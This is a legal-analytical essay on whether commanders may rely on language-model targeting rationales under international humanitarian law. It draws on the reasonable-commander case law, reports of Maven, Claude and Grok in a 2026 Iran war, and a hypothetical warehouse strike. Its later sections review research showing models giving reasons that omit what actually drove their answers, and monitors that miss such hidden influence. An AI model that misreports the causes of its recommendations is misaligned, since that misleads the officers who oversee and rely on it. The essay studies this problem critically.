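# Reliance on Unfaithful AI Rationales and the Reasonable Military Commander Standard

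## The law of attack and the machine-written reason

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties fight armed conflicts, measures a decision to attack against the judgement of a reasonable military commander, an imagined competent officer who has only the information reasonably available at the time. Some of that information now comes from language models, AI systems that generate text. A model that helps with targeting can recommend a building for attack and generate a rationale, a statement of reasons for the recommendation. The rationale is faithful if it reports what actually produced the recommendation, and unfaithful otherwise. An unfaithful rationale can still be plausible, meaning it convinces a human reader.

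Commanders have always relied on other people's reports, and a machine-written reason resembles one. But if it omits what drove the recommendation, even a careful commander may weigh the wrong considerations. The main treaty on the conduct of attacks predates the technology by decades and has no provision on this problem, so any answer has to come from an attacker's general duties.

### What an attacker must do

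Most of those duties are in Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977), which covers wars between states. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Both conditions can lapse. A warehouse full of rockets is a military objective, but once the army has moved the rockets out and has no plan to bring in more, the building is a civilian object again, and a record from the earlier period proves little about its status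 today.

Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take to verify the target and spare civilians. Besides a general duty of constant care, it requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase wide enough to cover staff officers as well as the commander who approves the strike, to do "everything feasible to verify" that the objective is a military one (Article 57(2)(a)(i)). The treaty prescribes no method of verification and no degree of certainty. Article 57 does not define "feasible", but the word is usually read to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including both humanitarian and military considerations. Some states recorded their own reading when they joined the treaty. Algeria's declaration, in the copy that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) keeps, ties feasibility to the circumstances and to "the information and means available at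 the time". On that reading, a force with better means of verification must do more to verify its targets.

After verifying the target, the same people must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it (Article 57(2)(a)(ii)). Under the rule of proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii)), they must also refrain from any attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". "Expected" and "anticipated" refer to forecasts, so a commander answers for the civilian harm and military advantage that the attack looked likely to produce. The reliability of those forecasts depends on the information behind them.

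Even after an attack is approved, Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Unlike the duty to verify, this duty does not specify who must carry it out, and on its ordinary reading it applies to anyone in a position to stop the strike.

The Protocol has two presumptions for cases of doubt. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", and its examples are a place of worship, a house and a school. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using such an object for military action, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not. A warehouse is not among the examples, but they are introduced by "such as", so a lawyer can argue that the article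 also covers an ordinary commercial warehouse.

### Whom the rules bind

According to Wikiwand's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The Protocol therefore does not apply as a treaty to the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

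Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law, whether or not they have joined a treaty on the subject. The standard restatement is a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *Twenty years on* (2025) describes the work of collecting and assessing state practice from around the world for the study. Rules 14 to 21 closely follow the Protocol on proportionality and precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) applies the same rules to the Iran war, stating that an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify its targets and must cancel or suspend an attack when an error becomes apparent.

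The presumptions have been more contested as customary law than the duty to verify. For years, the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that custom contains a presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision reversed this position, and commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. The manual is the more immediate authority for an American commander, and its presumption also depends on the information available.

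### Where a language model enters

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, leaving the decision to a person. Armed forces use such systems at several points in a long process. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the American process, following the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate uses satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of possible strikes. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units that carry out the strikes. Pentagon policy still requires humans to select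 every target.

The American system in the news is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map-based screen that combines many streams of intelligence. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Much of its AI is computer vision, which finds objects in drone or satellite footage and marks them with a yellow box. Language models came later. According to CSIS, analysts can use them to ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and help develop possible courses of action.

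*Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, describes AI decision support as helping to "select, identify, prioritize, and validate targets". A language model can take part in each of these tasks. It can pick out a location from detections, intercepts and old files, rank candidate targets, and state whether the material supports a target that a person or another system has proposed. The Brennan Center has also listed evaluating the legality of strikes among the reported uses in Iran.

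Whatever its job, the model relies on output from other components, which make mistakes. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. These figures are old and the system has surely improved. But when a model turns a wrong image label into a fluent sentence, nothing in the sentence shows that the label was unreliable.

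Public sources are less clear about what reaches the commander at the end of this process. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration described by CSIS, an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions and receives relevant information and proposed courses of action. The explainer does not cover how, or whether, Maven displays a model's reasons for picking one building over another. Judging by commercial chat systems, the likely form is a recommendation, a short paragraph of reasons, and perhaps references to the image or intercept that the paragraph mentions. Such references are useful because an officer can open them and confirm that the cited item exists, but they cannot show that the item affected the recommendation. As Just Security observes, operators may receive target nominations without understanding how the system generated them.

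### The public record from Iran

American officials have confirmed in general terms that the military used AI in the Iran war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, spoke in March 2026 of "a variety of advanced AI tools". Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the total passed 13,000 within 38 days, a pace that raises legal questions of its own.

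Accounts of the language model's role differ. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, drawing on reports in the Washington Post and the Guardian, says that Anthropic's model Claude is built into Maven and that "the system" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Shoker and Dorsey likewise write that language models were used to identify and prioritise targets. Defense One reports that Claude provides no targeting recommendations directly and works as an interface that coordinates Maven's other modules. According to a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Part of the disagreement may be a matter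 of wording. If Maven produces a target list and Claude writes the text that an officer reads about it, "the system suggested targets" and "Claude does not create targets" are both true. That arrangement would also make unfaithful rationales more likely, because one component would be explaining what another had done.

In a June 2026 court filing in a lawsuit about air pollution, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated that a second model was deployed in Maven for missions that include targeting. The model was a government version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In the passages quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*, Stanley wrote that Maven "enabled" US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, while he credited Grok with "greatly increased operational efficiency". C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic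 Fury in a Mississippi AI data* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate on how operators used Grok. His statement supported a motion to dismiss a case that threatened the power supply of xAI's data centres, so he had good reason to stress how much the military needed the model. His account is also hard to reconcile with that of CSIS, which reports that Anthropic had powered Maven's language-model functions up to the time of writing and quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that the department had depended on a single AI vendor. Outsiders cannot say with confidence which model did what in the first four days of the war.

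The most scrutinized strike came on the first day, when a US missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children; Iranian officials put it higher. The building had once been part of an adjacent Revolutionary Guards naval base, but a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to preliminary findings reported in the Oman Observer, Central Command officers drew up the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military target. Investigators looked at whether AI was to blame, but officials thought it unlikely and pointed to human error, as did the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

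Later reporting complicated that account. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike, and O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes cited in media reports. The old record and the failure to check it remain the better-supported cause, though the Pentagon had still not released its findings as of 26 November 2026. None of these accounts describes a model giving reasons for attacking the school.

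No public source has identified a strike, at Minab or elsewhere, that resulted from an unfaithful rationale. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because an officer who acted on such a rationale would probably not know it was unfaithful, and neither would anyone else. To establish a case, investigators would need the model's inputs and its stated reasons. They would also need to rerun the model without the cited items to see whether the recommendation changed. All of that is on classified networks, where Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day by Stanley's figure, the equivalent of up to six million pages of text.

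### The warehouse

In a hypothetical war between two states, a language model in a decision-support system recommends attacking a warehouse that it identifies as a rocket store. Its rationale cites lorries coming and going at night and one intercepted message. An officer who opened the files would find both items as the rationale describes them.

The model based its recommendation on an old target-list entry for the warehouse, which was also in its input. It would have made the same recommendation without the lorries or the intercept. The rationale does not mention the entry, and the commander sees only the stated reasons.

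The outdated record in the example clearly resembles the one at Minab, but the machine-written reasons are hypothetical. The example leaves open whether the warehouse holds rockets. If the old entry is still right, the model has recommended a lawful target but misreported its reasons for doing so. If the army cleared the building out long ago, the lorries may be delivering flour.

Under Article 57 the commander must do everything feasible to find out whether the target is military or civilian. The rationale cites the traffic and the intercept, so a conscientious staff would examine those. They could pull the footage, count the lorries and have a second linguist check the message, and still not learn that the recommendation rested on an old database entry.

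## Who the reasonable commander is and what counts as available information

The "reasonable military commander" standard is less settled than its frequent repetition suggests. The phrase does not appear in Additional Protocol I. Henderson and Reece (2021), in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, point out that the duties in Article 57 fall on the people who plan, decide on or execute an attack, and that the phrase only describes the standard for judging their decisions. The standard developed outside the treaty, in criminal trials, a report to a prosecutor, and statements that states made when they joined the Protocol.

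### From Finnmark to Sarajevo

Discussions of the reasonable commander usually start with the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German colonel general whose forces devastated Finnmark, Norway's northernmost county, in late 1944. Rendulic told a US military tribunal at Nuremberg that he had believed a Soviet attack was imminent and that only scorched earth would delay it. He was wrong about the attack, but the judges acquitted him on the charge over the devastation because they felt obliged to take the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time". According to the Swedish Defence University's *Honest Errors?* (2021), their 1948 judgment, known as the Hostage case, laid the foundation for what lawyers now call the Rendulic Rule.

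The judges considered the information Rendulic had as well as his honesty, in a passage reprinted in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949). He knew that the Russians had land routes into the area and ships for landings behind his lines, and he had just lost his four best mountain divisions, which halved his army. He had little information about Russian intentions, and extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance "almost impossible", so the judges had reason to think he could not easily have found out more. In the closing words of the acquittal, transcribed in Fergus Murray Sculpture's *The Acquittal of Rendulic for the destruction of Finnmark*, they held that conditions as he saw them were "sufficient" for him to "honestly conclude" that military necessity was urgent, and that he might have judged badly but had committed no crime.

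The acquittal shocked Norwegians, and it still has critics. *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, a chapter in a book on the case, argues that the tribunal itself did not consider all the available information. Another Nuremberg court had convicted Rendulic's superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts 500 days earlier. In the trial transcript held by Harvard Law School, a general who had moved west through Finnmark with his brigade that winter testified that it was "quite clear" from the beginning that the Russians would not come. Even if this was clear to an officer on the other side, it is poor evidence of what Rendulic could have discovered. A more serious limit is that the case concerned the destruction of a region and the forced evacuation of its people, almost thirty years before the Protocol imposed a duty to verify targets.

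Lawyers usually trace the phrase "reasonable military commander" to a 2000 report to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A committee reviewing NATO's 1999 bombing campaign needed to decide whose values should govern when an attacker weighs civilian harm against military advantage. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably assign different values, and that commanders from different armed forces would not always agree either. It suggested relying on the judgement of the reasonable military commander, and accepted that there would be room for argument in close cases. The committee proposed this standard for value judgements. Lawyers have since applied it to finding facts as well, a different task in which military experience does not always help.

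For part of the campaign, NATO pilots flew above 15,000 feet, where they might be unable to verify a target with the naked eye. The committee did not consider this unlawful in itself. It said that air commanders had a duty to take practicable measures to distinguish military from civilian objects, and that modern technology had let them do so in the vast majority of cases. On this view, a force may give up one way of verifying targets if it has another that works.

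One incident in the report also shows how quickly the available information can change. On 12 April 1999 an aircraft attacked a railway bridge at the Grdelica gorge as a passenger train was crossing, and at least ten people died. The person guiding the first bomb saw movement on the bridge only at the last instant, too late to divert the bomb. He knew about that movement when he aimed a second bomb at the far end of the bridge, so the two releases need separate assessments. The committee found no incident in the campaign that required an investigation by the prosecutor.

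The fullest statement of the test is in the ICTY's *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, the 2003 trial judgement against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general accused of a campaign of shelling and sniping against civilians in Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected from it after making "reasonable use of the information available to him or her". They applied a similar test to the target's status, holding that nobody may attack an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes unless it is reasonable to believe, in the attacker's circumstances and with the attacker's information, that the enemy is using it for military action.

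The test imagines a reasonable person in the commander's circumstances, but that person may know things the commander did not. An officer who never looked at the map cannot defend himself by saying he did not know what was on it. On 1 June 1993 two mortar shells hit a football tournament in a Sarajevo car park, killing more than ten people and injuring about a hundred. The defence suggested that the gunners had been aiming at a military target, and some witnesses said that Bosnian government forces used a nuclear shelter about 100 metres away. A majority of the judges replied that mortar shells could hardly damage such a shelter, so it was not reasonable to believe that it was the target. The judges could not observe what the gunners believed, so the majority tested the claimed belief against what the gunners had done.

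### What "reasonably available" adds

When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that commanders and others responsible for attacks have to decide by assessing the information "from all sources" that is "reasonably available to them" at the time (*Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, International Review of the Red Cross, 1998). Australia's 1991 declaration is almost identical but omits "reasonably".

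"Available" alone could mean only what the commander had in hand, or everything that anyone in the force could conceivably have found. "Reasonably" rules out both extremes. The commander is responsible for information that a competent staff would have found, even if his own staff did not, but not for information that only an absurd effort would have produced.

Austria's declaration makes the information "actually available" at the time decisive, which favours a commander who did not look for more. Belgium's refers to relevant information that is then available and that it has been "feasible for him to obtain", so it expressly considers what the commander could have found out. Canada's uses the phrase "reasonably available", as Britain's does.

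Britain and Australia probably did not intend a real difference. Britain's 2004 military manual repeats the declaration without "reasonably", in the passage that Schmitt and Schauss (2019) quote in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, the report of an expert meeting that the ICRC co-organised in Quebec in 2016, states the rule with "reasonably available" and then illustrates it with the Australian text. In any case, Article 57 requires an Australian commander to do everything feasible to verify the target, and nobody can verify a target by consulting only the information they already have. For target verification, the treaty therefore requires the effort that "reasonably" implies.

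The words "from all sources", which Britain and Australia both use, may matter more to a commander who uses a decision-support system, because a paragraph the system displays is one source, even if it draws on many data feeds.

### Known, obtainable and used

An investigator who asks whether a commander acted on the information reasonably available has to establish three separate things.

Available information can mean what the commander actually knew when he approved the attack, which people with access to briefing notes, chat logs and testimony can usually establish. It can also mean what the commander and staff could feasibly have learned in the time they had. The legal scholar Gary Solis, quoted in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future* (Townley, 2017), combines knowledge and effort when he writes that the attacker's state of mind depends on the facts he knew "after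 a conscientious gathering of such facts as were available to him".

The remaining question, and the one the Galić judges stressed, is how the commander used the information. An officer who treats a file as current despite the ten-year-old date on its cover has the information but has misused it.

A decision can be sound on one of these points and fail on another. The strike on the school in Minab is an example. If the reports are right that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, they had the crucial information but did not use it properly. If no warning reached them, the question is whether someone could have compared the old record with recent imagery, which would have shown the fence between the school and the naval base. These would be different failures, and different people would be answerable for them.

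Knowledge is also spread across a headquarters. The commander does not know everything his analysts know, but he can ask them, and how far he must ask depends on his duty to check the reports he receives.

### Honest or reasonable

On a subjective reading of the standard, a commander complies if he honestly believed that the attack was lawful given what he knew. On an objective reading, he complies only if a reasonable commander in his place could have believed it. A purely subjective test rewards officers for asking fewer questions, because they then have fewer reasons to doubt. The risk of a purely objective test is that it replaces a soldier's preferences with a judge's.

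Most official formulas combine subjective and objective elements. Under a 1992 Canadian manual, which the ICTY cited in a footnote to the Galić judgement, one considers "the honest judgement of responsible commanders" and then assesses "what a reasonable person would do". Even the judges in Rendulic's case, who used the word "honestly", required the conditions to be sufficient for his conclusion.

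Henderson and Reece favour the reasonable military commander standard, an objective test modelled on a soldier, but complain that courts have done little to explain it. Their main example is the Prlić case at the Yugoslavia tribunal, on the destruction of the Old Bridge at Mostar. The trial judges found that the bridge was essential to the other side's combat operations and supplies. They then held the harm to civilians disproportionate, with very little explanation of how they had weighed it against the bridge's military importance. The appeal judges decided the point on another ground, so they never tested the reasoning about proportionality. Gisel's report of the Quebec meeting, which brought together about 20 experts from 16 countries, records that nobody disputed that the principle of proportionality exists, but that each of its key concepts was controversial. The report starts from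 the premise that commanders make decisions based on reasonably available information, under all the rules on the conduct of hostilities.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether an attack broke the rules with whether a particular person committed a crime. The Galić judges held that the crime of attacking civilians must be wilful, which covers recklessness but not mere negligence, and that the crime of disproportionate attack requires knowledge of the circumstances that made excessive casualties likely. Article 57 requires neither. An honest but careless commander can therefore fail to do everything feasible, and put his state in breach, without being a war criminal. Townley likewise says of Rendulic's defence that a good intention does not help an attacker who skipped feasible precautions.

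The Galić judges also wrote that the prosecution must show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. "Should have been aware" sounds like negligence, though the judges insisted that negligence is not enough. They narrowed the phrase by requiring proof that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a combatant. For the precautions, the objective reading is stronger, because "everything feasible" describes conduct and not a state of mind.

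### No hindsight

The states are close to unanimous that information learned after a decision should not count in judging it. Germany declared in 1991 that a decision must be judged on all the information available at the relevant time "and not on the basis of hindsight". The ICTY listed similar declarations by eight other states and noted that no party had objected. Canada's declaration expressly excludes information that "has subsequently come to light".

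The main reason is that a commander must be able to follow the rule before he attacks, and he can't if it depends on what is later found in the rubble. Results are also a bad guide to the quality of a decision, as the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina showed. By Townley's account, the trial judges treated artillery impacts more than 200 metres from a lawful objective as unlawful attacks, found that 4.5% of impacts were that far away, and inferred criminal intent. Military lawyers were alarmed, and in 2012 the appeal judges rejected the 200-metre standard and acquitted him.

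Nasu, in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, sees a widening gap between how commanders apply the law before an attack and how outside reviewers apply it afterwards. He attributes the gap largely to the constraints on reviewers, who must judge an attack from the damage it caused because the targeting file is secret. He worries that soldiers will lose confidence in the law. But a military's own reviews also miss evidence, and Townley cites criticism that the Pentagon rarely interviewed witnesses or survivors of its air strikes.

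The bar on hindsight also applies when the outcome favors the commander. A commander who bombs a building on a guess and happens to hit a rocket store has still failed to verify the target. Investigators can use evidence found after a strike to establish what information was obtainable beforehand, such as a recovered log proving that a warning was in the database that morning. They cannot blame the commander for a fact that no feasible effort would have revealed at the time.

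### How sure is sure enough

Even if everyone agreed on what information counts, they would still have to decide how strongly it must indicate that a target is lawful. The Protocol's presumptions apply "in case of doubt", but soldiers almost always have some doubt. Schmitt and Schauss examined the drafting records and found that the delegates had not settled how much certainty is required.

Later texts fill the gap in different ways. Under Britain's declaration, a person is presumed civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information, and the presumption does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops. A 2009 expert manual on air and missile warfare refers to doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. American forces in Afghanistan and Iraq used "positive identification", defined as "reasonable certainty", although Schmitt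 and Schauss regard that as a policy and not a legal threshold. ICRC guidance, also from 2009, calls for as much certainty as can reasonably be achieved given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would cause. Under all of these standards, speculation is not enough to justify an attack.

Schmitt and Schauss argue against any fixed threshold. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the law allows. They express this as an inequality in which an attack is lawful if the value of its desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by the probability of that harm. The probability of achieving the effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the strike will destroy it, and whether its destruction will have the intended effect.

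A simplified version makes the consequences easier to see. Suppose that the strike will certainly destroy the building and that destroying a real military target will certainly have the desired effect. Let *p* be the probability that the building is military, *V* the value of destroying it if it is, and *H* the harm of destroying it if it is civilian. The inequality becomes

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* / (*V* + *H*).

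If the harm of a mistake is four times the military value, the attacker needs to be more than 80% sure that the building is a military target. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the military value is four times the harm, the threshold falls to 20%, so the attacker may bomb a building that is probably civilian.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically and decline to name a threshold. Even so, that last result is hard to reconcile with the Galić test. A commander who thinks a building has a four-in-five chance of being civilian does not reasonably believe that it is military, however useful its destruction would be. The formula also makes target identification depend on a kind of balancing that the Protocol reserves for incidental harm from attacks on targets already identified as military.

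Adil Haque, a legal scholar whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, sets a higher minimum. The attacker must reasonably believe that the person is a lawful target, so the evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be weighty enough to support a belief at all. Above that minimum, the certainty Haque requires rises steeply as the target's military value falls, because he considers it worse to kill an innocent person than to spare a dangerous one. Schmitt and Schauss object that this imports moral philosophy into the law. The scholar Geoffrey Corn instead borrows from American rules on police searches. He would accept reasonable suspicion for obvious military equipment but require something like probable cause before an attack on an object normally in civilian use.

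They all accept that context matters but disagree about the minimum certainty required. Haque is more persuasive when there is time to look again, since the presumptions would do very little if a high enough military value could override them. Schmitt and Schauss are more persuasive about emergencies, when waiting also puts lives at risk. Their formula has a further weakness when AI supplies the rationale, because it needs an estimate of *p*, and a commander who takes that estimate from a convincing rationale may be far too confident.

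### The warehouse file

The commander in the warehouse example has a recommendation and two stated reasons for it. The relevant facts are sorted below by whether he had them, could have obtained them, or had no ordinary way of seeing them.

| Fact | Position before the attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries come and go at night | In hand | The rationale cites the traffic, and the footage is on file |
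| One intercepted message | In hand | The rationale cites it, and a linguist can recheck it |
| An old target-list entry, with its date | Obtainable | The entry was in the material given to the model, and staff could search the target list |
| What the lorries carry | Perhaps obtainable | Further surveillance might show it, if time and aircraft allow |
| The recommendation rested on the old entry | Hidden | The rationale omits it, and nothing in the files reveals it |
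| The lorries and the message made no difference | Hidden | Only a test such as rerunning the model without them would expose it |

The commander's legal position depends heavily on the old entry. A search of the force's own target list would probably take minutes, so under the British, Canadian or Belgian wording the entry counts as available even if nobody opened it. Austria's phrase "actually available" gives the commander a better argument, though not an especially good one, since his own side held the record. Anyone who saw the entry's date would have had an obvious reason to ask whether the rockets had been confirmed since.

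Night traffic and a single message are consistent with a rocket store, but also with a wholesaler who avoids daytime air raids. They might support a reasonable belief that the warehouse held rockets if a launch was imminent and there was no time to look further. But a warehouse does not move, so if the commander could have waited a day for footage of the lorries unloading, the case for striking on the existing evidence is weak, and the high value of a rocket store does not make it stronger.

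Suppose an investigator reruns the model a month later and finds that it would have recommended the strike even without the lorries or the message. Because hindsight is barred, the investigator cannot treat the commander as having known this. The finding can count against the commander only if the staff could feasibly have run the same test before the attack, and whether they had reason to run it depends on what they knew about the tool's defects.

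## What makes a rationale unfaithful, and how often it happens

Whether the warehouse staff had reason to rerun the model depends partly on how common its defect is. Researchers have tried to measure how often rationales are unfaithful using exam questions, patient records and opinion prompts. Published rates range from about 6% to 99%, partly because researchers use "faithful" for different properties and count different cases.

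### What "faithful" means

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact definition: an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they relate to one another, even if it leaves out most of the internal computation. The paper discusses the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models generate before an answer, but the definition applies equally well to a short paragraph of reasons.

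They split the definition into four requirements. Each stated reason must be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the conclusion. The conclusion must causally depend on the stated reasoning, not on something the text never mentions. The text must be complete, meaning it discloses all the critical causes. Finally, the reasoning should be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

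The warehouse rationale fails on relevance, dependence and completeness, because it cites two items that made no difference and omits the old target-list entry that did. It might pass on soundness, since an analyst could well cite night traffic and a suspicious message. Barez and colleagues say soundness is not a strict requirement, but then list it among the jointly necessary conditions. Soundness is better left out, because a rationale that accurately reports a model's bad reasoning is still faithful, and an officer can see the mistake.

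*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Good results don't establish faithfulness either. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the right answers, but the highlighting has nothing to do with how the tool works. Likewise, an officer who has approved fifty sound strikes on a model's advice has evidence about its recommendations but hardly any about its reasons for them.

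Whether a rationale is faithful is also separate from whether the facts it states are true. The lorries did come at night and someone did send the message, but the rationale is still unfaithful. If the model had instead mistaken a water tank for a launcher and recommended the strike for that reason, a rationale citing the launcher would be faithful but false.

Some researchers use "faithful" to mean accurate to a source document. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked 22 versions of language models to summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one's central claim agreed with the model's existing knowledge and the other's contradicted it. All the models were less accurate on the contradicting documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and some summaries reversed the claim without any indication of the change.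 The equivalent in the warehouse example would be a rationale that reports an intercept about flour as one about rockets. An officer could catch that error by reading the intercept, but reading it would not reveal a cause that the rationale had omitted.

Nor does a faithful rationale make the recommendation correct. The warehouse gives four combinations:

| | The warehouse holds rockets and is a lawful target | The army has moved the rockets out, and the warehouse is a civilian object |
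|---|---|---|
| **Faithful rationale**, citing the old target-list entry | The entry is still right. The officer sees that the case rests on an old record and can look for newer evidence, which would support the strike. | The entry is out of date. The officer sees what the case rests on and knows what to check. |
| **Unfaithful rationale**, citing the lorries and the intercept | The model has picked a lawful target and misreported why. The strike destroys rockets, and nobody has cause to examine the model. | The officer checks the lorries and the message and finds both as described. The mistake survives the check. |

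A force that reviews only whether its strikes hit military objectives cannot tell the two rows apart.

Jacovi and Goldberg would object to a table with only two rows. They argue that every explanation loses some information about the model, so researchers can nearly always find a counter-example, and the practical question is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task. That seems right, since a rationale that cited the old entry and omitted a minor detection would belong in the top row for any purpose a commander has.

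### Changing the input

The most direct test is to change the model's input and run it again. For the warehouse, an analyst would run the model on the whole file and record the recommendation and the reasons, then delete the lorry footage and the intercept, keep the old entry, and rerun the model. If the model still recommends the strike, the reasons it gave were not necessary for that recommendation.

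That result alone is not conclusive, because either the entry or the cited items might have been enough on their own. So the analyst also deletes the entry and restores the lorries and the intercept. If the recommendation disappears, it depended on the entry and the rationale is unfaithful. If it survives, the rationale was incomplete, but the stated reasons were sufficient. The analyst needs to run each version many times because a model can answer the same prompt differently. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive and adds that merely asking for an explanation may influence the decision.

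Laboratory studies usually add a cue rather than remove one. The experimenter asks a question twice, the second time with a hint such as a professor's supposed opinion, and looks at the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. If the reasoning does not mention the hint, the experimenter scores it as unfaithful. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%, though both models are now long out of date.

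Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested models under conditions closer to the way a targeting tool gets its information. They asked 15 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, questions on which people disagree, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. With each question they included material that revealed the user's view, either as a plain summary or as raw data, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the output of a software tool, as a database result would.

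The researchers measured how often an answer followed the user's view although the reasoning recorded no decision to do so:

unrecorded influence = *f* × (1 − *m*)

Here *f* is the share of answers that follow the cue, and *m* is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision. If half the answers follow the cue and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, the rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20% of all cases.

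On all 15 models, the rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user message. Raw material raised the rate in 28 of 30 comparisons. The researchers then instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the rate rose for cues in user messages.

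Other models also read the transcripts to look for the influence. The stronger of these monitors scored between 0.71 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the cue came through a tool, access to the reasoning did not detectably help this monitor.

An old target-list entry would probably also reach a model as a database result. But the cues in this experiment were users' preferences, to which models tend to defer, while a record of a rocket store is evidence that an honest analysis would openly cite. The effect would probably run in the same direction in targeting, but its size may differ.

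An officer could also ask the model why it made its recommendation. Hao, Chen and colleagues tested this kind of follow-up question in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026). They asked three models for ranked lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They used 50 questions for which one item, such as Einstein, appeared in over 99% of answers. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave that item out, and let the model continue. The share of lists with the expected item fell by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of sentence.

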